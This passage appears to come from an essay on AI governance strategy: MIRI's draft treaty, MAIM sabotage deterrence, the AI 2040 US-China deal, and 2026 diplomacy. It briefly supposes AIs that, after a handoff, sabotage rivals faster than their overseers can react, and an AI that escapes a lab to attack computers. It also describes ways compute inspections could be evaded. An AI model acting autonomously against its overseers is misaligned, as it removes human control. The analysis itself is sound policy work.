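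After a handoff, the AIs could buy time themselves. Redwood Research mentions that they might make agreements with foreign rivals, sabotage them, lobby for new policies, or persuade other developers to use better safety methods. Sabotage, the most forceful of these, resembles a pivotal act, except that AIs would judge whether to attack a competitor. Redwood wants the AIs to remain correctable by a group of people or a human-run institution. But AIs that think more than 30 times as fast as humans could plan and begin an attack before those people understood why.

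### The view that AI labor cannot come first

MIRI's leaders doubt that anyone can get a handoff right. According to Carlsmith, their position as of early 2024 was that humanity should not try to solve alignment at its present level of intelligence. Instead, people should first enhance human minds, for example by running copies of them as software, and the enhanced people should then work on alignment. This would probably take a long time, so the world would need a lasting global pause. MIRI's 2017 plan had the reverse order, with a minimal aligned AGI coming before the long stable period.

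Connor Leahy and colleagues (2024), whom Carlsmith quotes, make a simpler version of the objection. They argue that a plan to let AI do the alignment research gets the order wrong, because developers have to align the AI before they can safely use it for that. They say the plan never explains how the problem gets solved. Carlsmith's answer is the sweet spot, where a developer could use a system it does not fully trust because the system has no way to take over. This answer fails if every system capable enough to do the research is also capable of taking over.

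Carlsmith puts a heavy burden of proof on any strategy that relies on restraint or human research alone, because he is hopeful about automated alignment research and pessimistic about long global pauses. He thinks giving up AI labor now would mean giving up the most powerful tool available, though also the most dangerous. He still wants restraint, because if alignment proves hard, the AIs working on it will need as much time as they can get.

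MIRI's plan could use AI labor, since AIs might speed up research on enhancing minds. The *Distillation* estimates, with great uncertainty, that a programme costing perhaps trillions of dollars and using enormous amounts of AI labor could produce working copies of human minds within three to five years. It considers this very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, want a halt to begin before AI reaches that level. According to Bostrom, they propose in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations enforce an open-ended worldwide ban on advanced AI, and they also suggest genetically engineering a group of exceptionally intelligent people to guide humanity through the transition. Those people would have to grow up first, which would take longer than any of Greenblatt's plans allows. Only governments could impose a halt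 that long, and MIRI has drafted a treaty for it.

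## Slowing AI by agreement or by threat between states, 2025 to 2026

The US and China would both have to take part in the long halt that MIRI wants, because nearly all the leading AI projects are in one country or the other. That would be easier if each preferred to hold back as long as the other did, as in Carlsmith's race example. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Carlsmith does not say how much you care about who wins, so the values in the table are invented: 100 for a world your country leads, 50 for a world the rival leads, 75 for a compromise, and 0 for extinction.

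| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 67.5 | 20 |
| You rush | 50 | 35 |

Each figure is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of the world that follows (0.9 × 75 = 67.5, for example). If both countries rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

If the rival holds back, you do better by holding back too, so a joint slowdown can last even if nobody enforces it. Without enforcement, it could not last in a prisoner's dilemma, where you would gain by rushing whatever the rival did. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if you put very little value on a world that the rival leads, below about 11. If that world is worth 0 to you, the compromise is worth 50, a joint slowdown 45, and rushing alone still 50.

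Carlsmith adds that your own rush may create danger on top of the rival's. Suppose the two countries' systems fail independently and either failure kills everyone. If both build, the chance of survival is 20 percent, so rushing is worth 15 even if the survivors get the compromise. Holding back is worth 20, so it is the better choice even against a rival who rushes.

In the original table, a race is also stable, because neither state wants to be the only one to stop. Holding back makes sense for a state only if it thinks the chance that its rival is rushing is below about 54 percent. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary would put different numbers in the table, with 100 for rushing alone and 75 for a joint slowdown, and would rush whatever the rival did. Anyone who wants a slowdown between states therefore has to reassure leaders who suspect their rival is rushing and find a way to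 restrain those who don't believe in the danger.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposed slowing AI through threats between states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a major power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might die if it lost control. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear war.

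A country could start by secretly corrupting a rival's model, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. To keep the conflict under control, Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build AI data centres far from cities, and let one another see some of what went on inside them.

Like a pivotal act, sabotage stops a dangerous project without its owner's consent. But Yudkowsky imagined one group using a very powerful AI to stop everyone else, whereas under MAIM at least two governments can stop whoever is ahead with spies, hackers and missiles they already have, so nobody has to align an AI first. Yudkowsky had argued that nothing people could do without AGI would prevent a rival from building an unsafe one. MAIM is a reasonable answer to him while a dangerous project needs a huge data centre, but not if a few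 thousand ordinary chips become enough, since nobody could find and destroy them all.

Critch had objected to AI companies planning attacks on their competitors. Governments are better suited than companies to control such plans, and these threats only work if they are public. But the fear he described would remain, because a country that expects sabotage has a reason to hide its best project and finish it before anyone notices.

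A threat can restrain even a leader who considers the danger imaginary, because he still fears the rival. In his version of the table, he gets 75 by holding back. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of stopping his project, and being stopped leaves him with 75 minus some penalty, holding back becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 6 points. If the chance is only 30 percent, the penalty has to exceed 58. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, makes the same point in general terms, that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. The paper suggests that such a standoff may arise by default.

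The US and Israel have attacked Iran's nuclear programme, the Allies sabotaged Germany's during the Second World War, and the US used cyber sabotage against North Korea's. These precedents show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but not that the threat of sabotage makes anyone give up. Iran replaced its damaged centrifuges and went on enriching uranium, and North Korea built its bomb.

AI projects may also be harder to monitor than nuclear ones, because a training run for a better customer-service model looks much like one for a system that could automate AI research. METR had to examine Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving, and a foreign intelligence service would have to learn as much without the company's cooperation. If the last stage of progress takes a few months and the rival needs that long to confirm its suspicions, its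 threat will come too late.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over racing because deterrence slows both sides together. The main risk it identifies is that AI will improve surveillance until covert sabotage becomes infeasible. If the leading projects also resisted cyberattacks, the only threat left would be a missile strike, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Without a milder response, such as secretly ruining a training run, a government would have to choose between war and surrender, and its rival might bet that it would surrender.

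None of this requires AI labor, though it could help spies find weaknesses in a rival's network and help the rival repair them, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company's own defences. People set the limits and decide whether to strike. The threat gives everyone more time below the limit, but nobody has to use that time for safety, and neither side learns anything from the other's research.

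### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that states agree to ban superintelligence until people can build it safely. The team thought this might take decades. They estimated that a pause by the US alone would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the US and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, it would probably last a couple of years, until the next closest developer caught up. They therefore proposed that the two countries lead a coalition that others would join willingly or under pressure.

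The limits concern the total number of computing operations a developer uses to train a model:

- **Below 10²² operations**, anyone could train without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, a developer would need approval, and the coalition would monitor the run.
- **Above 10²⁴**, nobody could train at all.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 and about a quarter of the compute the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and a limit that is too high could be fatal.

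Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At half that speed, 16 chips would take two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. A hundred such groups training one model together over the internet could reach the upper limit in two weeks if their connections were fast enough. The coalition would therefore also have to know where the chips were.

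Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, informers and surprise inspections. Because few factories can make advanced chips, inspectors could track new ones from the factory. At first they would have permanent physical access to the monitored buildings and check whether the chips were serving users of existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this checking, so that the chips could be put to more uses with fewer visits. Washington and Beijing would each collect their own evidence, so neither would have to trust the other or a neutral body.

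Counting chips would not be enough. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a run at the upper limit would achieve in five years what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today (10²⁴ × 3⁵). Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make cheating easier to hide, which would also make some ordinary computer science a crime. Officials would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. This is the hardest part of the agreement to check, because research can't be detected from electricity use as a data centre can.

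People would do nearly all the work of making the agreement, inspecting the chips and, during the halt, trying to solve alignment. The public could keep using existing AI, but the halt would come before AI systems could automate AI research, so it would give up most of the AI labor that Carlsmith hopes to use in the sweet spot. It would delay arrival for a very long time, with little of the help that makes end time valuable. This makes sense only for someone who, like MIRI, expects AI labor to be untrustworthy by the time it is useful.

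The team acknowledges that under the agreement the US would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, companies and markets would lose money, the world would lose useful inventions, and governments could abuse their new powers. They accept these downsides because they think even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They believe the agreement would have worked technically if governments had adopted it immediately, but expect it to become less effective as algorithms improve and chips spread. They wrote out the full text, and a version that countries could adopt in stages, so that leaders would have something ready if they changed their minds.

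### How AI 2040 moves superintelligence by ten years

The AI Futures Project considered a ban like MIRI's and called it Plan S, for "shut it down". Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would spare people much social upheaval, but he feared that a new president might abandon it and leave the world where it started. If a deal had, for illustration, a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. Astral Codex Ten cites New START, the nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.

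AI 2040 describes a deal between the US and China that allows AI to keep advancing. In the late 2020s, AI research is about to accelerate out of control, and without a deal somebody would build superintelligence in 2030. A US president proposes joint regulation, and China accepts because it is also worried and is losing the race. In the early 2030s, the two governments jointly raise a ceiling on AI's abilities in small steps. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, at the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives around 2040, once people are confident that their AIs are aligned.

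The two countries first need to find the chips. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and investigators can trace most of the others through their sellers' records. The authors estimate that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The owners would then move them to licensed sites that the other country's inspectors could visit, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites". New chips would go there straight from the factory.

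Devices at each site would show both governments what the chips were doing. One method is to record the work that enters and leaves each group of chips, and let inspectors repeat a random sample to check that the records are true. If they repeated 1 percent of the work, a forbidden training run split into 1,000 pieces would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping the check (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). The check would not cover chips that never reached a licensed site. The technology isn't finished, but Astral Codex Ten expects that it would take one or two years to develop. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

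The companies would also have to publish how they train their models, but not the finished model weights or their customers' conversations. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls AI 2040 basically an arms control deal, an old and simple idea, but focuses on the added benefit of openness. Outside scientists could see which methods were frightening, and companies could stop using them.

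If the deal collapsed, there might by then be ten or a hundred times as much compute as when it began, and a renewed race would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. This is the overhang argument on a larger scale. The last proposed precaution is therefore to make the new data centres easy to destroy. Each side might hold a switch that could disable the other's, or the US might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where a rival could bomb the machines without killing anyone or starting a world war. This borrows the logic of MAIM, but each country would agree to expose its own machines, so the threat would be easier to carry out and should surprise nobody.

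AIs do far more of the work in AI 2040 than in the other two proposals. They monitor one another for misbehavior, while AI forecasters advise voters and politicians, whose support the deal needs. Once AIs match the best experts, vast numbers of them work on alignment. They also do most other jobs, so only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work by 2036 or 2037, and the rest live largely on a government dividend. People negotiate the deal, send the inspectors, decide when to raise the ceiling, and judge whether the AIs are safe enough for the next step. They can prolong the pause if alignment remains unsolved.

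The authors give something like this deal a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it happens. He compared the deal to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, and said every other plan he knew of was worse.

### Hidden chips

The remaining 1.5 percent of chips matter because a country could hide them and train a dangerous AI in secret. The authors estimate that such a project would need more than a decade, but this depends on how much research slows down when compute is scarce. If speed were proportional to compute, a project with 1.5 percent of a country's chips would need 67 years to make the progress that all of them could make in one. If speed rose only with the square root of compute, it would need about eight. The race in AI 2040 stops when superintelligence is perhaps a year away, so in that case a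 secret project might reach it in about eight years, which is uncomfortably soon.

If the inspected stock of chips doubled every year, the hidden chips would make up less than 0.05 percent of the total after five years, and the legal projects would be far more powerful than the secret one. But a misaligned superintelligence could be dangerous even if it started on a small share of the world's chips, and the openness that protects everyone else would give the secret project a steady supply of new ideas. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

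A state that caught a rival cheating would also have to decide how to respond. Inspectors can tell a president that chips are missing from a site, but he may doubt their report or decide that a few thousand missing chips don't justify destroying the rival's data centres.

### Published algorithms and small hardware

In the comments on the LessWrong post announcing AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, the most persistent critic argued that controlling data centres would not be enough. Researchers who can talk freely might discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and inspectors could do nothing about that. The critic wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the US has restricted military research on radar since the Second World War, and to let Chinese and American officials be stationed permanently in each other's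 laboratories.

Kokotajlo's team hoped that openness would slow such discoveries, because a company that must publish a better algorithm immediately cannot profit from keeping it secret and so has less reason to look for one. The critic replied that most scientific progress has come from people giving ideas away, such as the Google researchers who published the transformer. Others in the discussion added that some researchers want to publish and some companies gain by moving first. Romeo Dean, a co-author, conceded in a podcast that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation rather than openness.

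The proposal would also steer progress towards larger training runs, which inspectors can see, and away from better algorithms. One commenter thought most new algorithms depend on large-scale computing, so a small laboratory could not do much with them. If the commenter is right, a sudden breakthrough on cheap hardware is unlikely, and counting chips remains a reasonable way to control AI. Otherwise, MIRI's draft has the advantage because it would ban the research itself, but only if states could detect researchers who ignored the ban.

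Secrecy would not keep the efficient algorithm from the two governments if their officials worked in each other's laboratories, and each government could then run it in secret. The deal would survive only if both were too afraid of the AI to use it. The critic admitted that this would still be very bad news, but thought any delay gave humanity more time to find a way out. The AI Futures Project added that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

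Another reader doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by judging each new algorithm. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a training method that makes its model more pleasant to use and slightly smarter. A small American agency, busy with complaints about bias and environmental harm, raises the alarm only after other companies have copied the method. He guessed that such regulation could at most halve the pace of progress. He would rather destroy most of the chips and the machines that make them, since governments are better at controlling physical objects. If the deal then collapsed, he thought rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI would take 10 to 20 years.

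Kokotajlo thought this might be as good as the team's own plan or better. But he worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world that had destroyed the rest. In AI 2040 the project would face much stronger legal AIs, but after the destruction it might have the most powerful AI on Earth. The reader replied that such a project could not build a robot army unnoticed in a world where nobody else had one, and that countries willing to destroy their own factories would certainly bomb it. They did not settle the question. Buterin's soft pause would have left the hardware in place but switched off.

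### Terms that both capitals could accept

Even if inspection worked, both governments would have to want the deal. In AI 2040, the US tries to attract China by giving up its lead in algorithms, publishing research that Chinese companies could then read. Kokotajlo calls this a serious concession and part of the reason Beijing might accept. In return, the US would keep an advantage in compute.

American officials who want to stay ahead of China are unlikely to see this as a fair trade. They would be giving away knowledge they could never take back in exchange for a lead in chips that China would be able to destroy. Kokotajlo replied that governments could change the terms. But every change that makes the deal more acceptable to Washington gives Beijing less reason to sign, and vice versa, so the room for compromise depends on how much both fear the alternative. As in the race example, a government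 that sees no danger would need to be compensated for slowing down.

A reader also objected that AI 2040 treats China as if it had one set of interests. A deal that made ordinary Chinese people much richer might still weaken Xi Jinping and the officials around him, who would have to approve it. Someone replied that these leaders would be in greater danger if the US won the race, and that China had too little compute to win without major breakthroughs that it kept secret. The same person added that Chinese leaders did not yet treat AI as more than an important economic and military technology. That weakens the reply, because leaders who don't expect superintelligence won't fear losing a race to build it.

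Others thought that each country would always gain by building an AI slightly more powerful than the deal allowed. In the first table, a leader would not gain, because the extra danger outweighs the advantage, but that table includes only a full rush and a full stop. Exceeding the limit by 5 percent might add almost no danger and still bring some advantage, so both countries might gradually build more powerful AIs even if neither wanted a race. A defender of the deal said that countries sometimes keep their promises out of honour. Inspection is a stronger safeguard against small violations, provided someone punishes them.

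By July 2026 Kokotajlo had come to favour regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules. He argued that Chinese companies depend heavily on American advances, so slowing the US would slow them too. He suggested, for example, that the law could require companies to use at least 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving at most 20 percent for research. Such a rule would let the US show restraint before asking China to do the same. But if China depends less on the US than he thinks, the rule would mostly use up the American lead.

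### What governments agreed to in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter from employees of AI companies, asked in particular for tools to pace automated AI research. These might include devices that show what a data centre is doing and AI inspectors that examine records without revealing them. The same tools could support a domestic law, a deal among companies or a treaty. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation among governments. Anthropic could start bringing in evaluators on its own, and OpenAI promised to follow, but only governments could arrange cooperation among themselves.

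When Xi visited the White House that month, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement that calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a Chinese one that calls it an "AI Dialogue". The next exchange was to take place by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

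A channel of this kind would be useful under any of the three proposals. If an AI escaped from a Chinese laboratory and attacked American computers, a quick explanation could keep Washington from mistaking it for an act of war. But the channel wouldn't delay any training runs. The US and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles nine years later, which would be too long a wait under most of the forecasts that worry people in this debate.

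The US government showed little interest in slowing down. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that at the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Shared tests could help both sides recognise a dangerous model, as any agreement would require, but neither country promised not to release one.

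Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the assembled leaders that the US opposed global regulation that could control AI, while Xi asked the two countries to address its security risks together. That request is easier for a country that is behind to make. Outsiders would learn much more from Beijing's answer to an offer of inspections of its data centres, but no American president has made that offer.

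Trump and Xi agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The agreement limits how armies use AI, but not how powerful companies can make it. Neither report describes any way to check that either side complies, and software that takes the final decision away from an officer would be much harder to find than a data centre.

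Bessent also said that the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes those restrictions as one of the main disputes still dividing the two governments. Any bargain like the one in AI 2040, which fixes how much compute each country may have, would have to cover the restrictions. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
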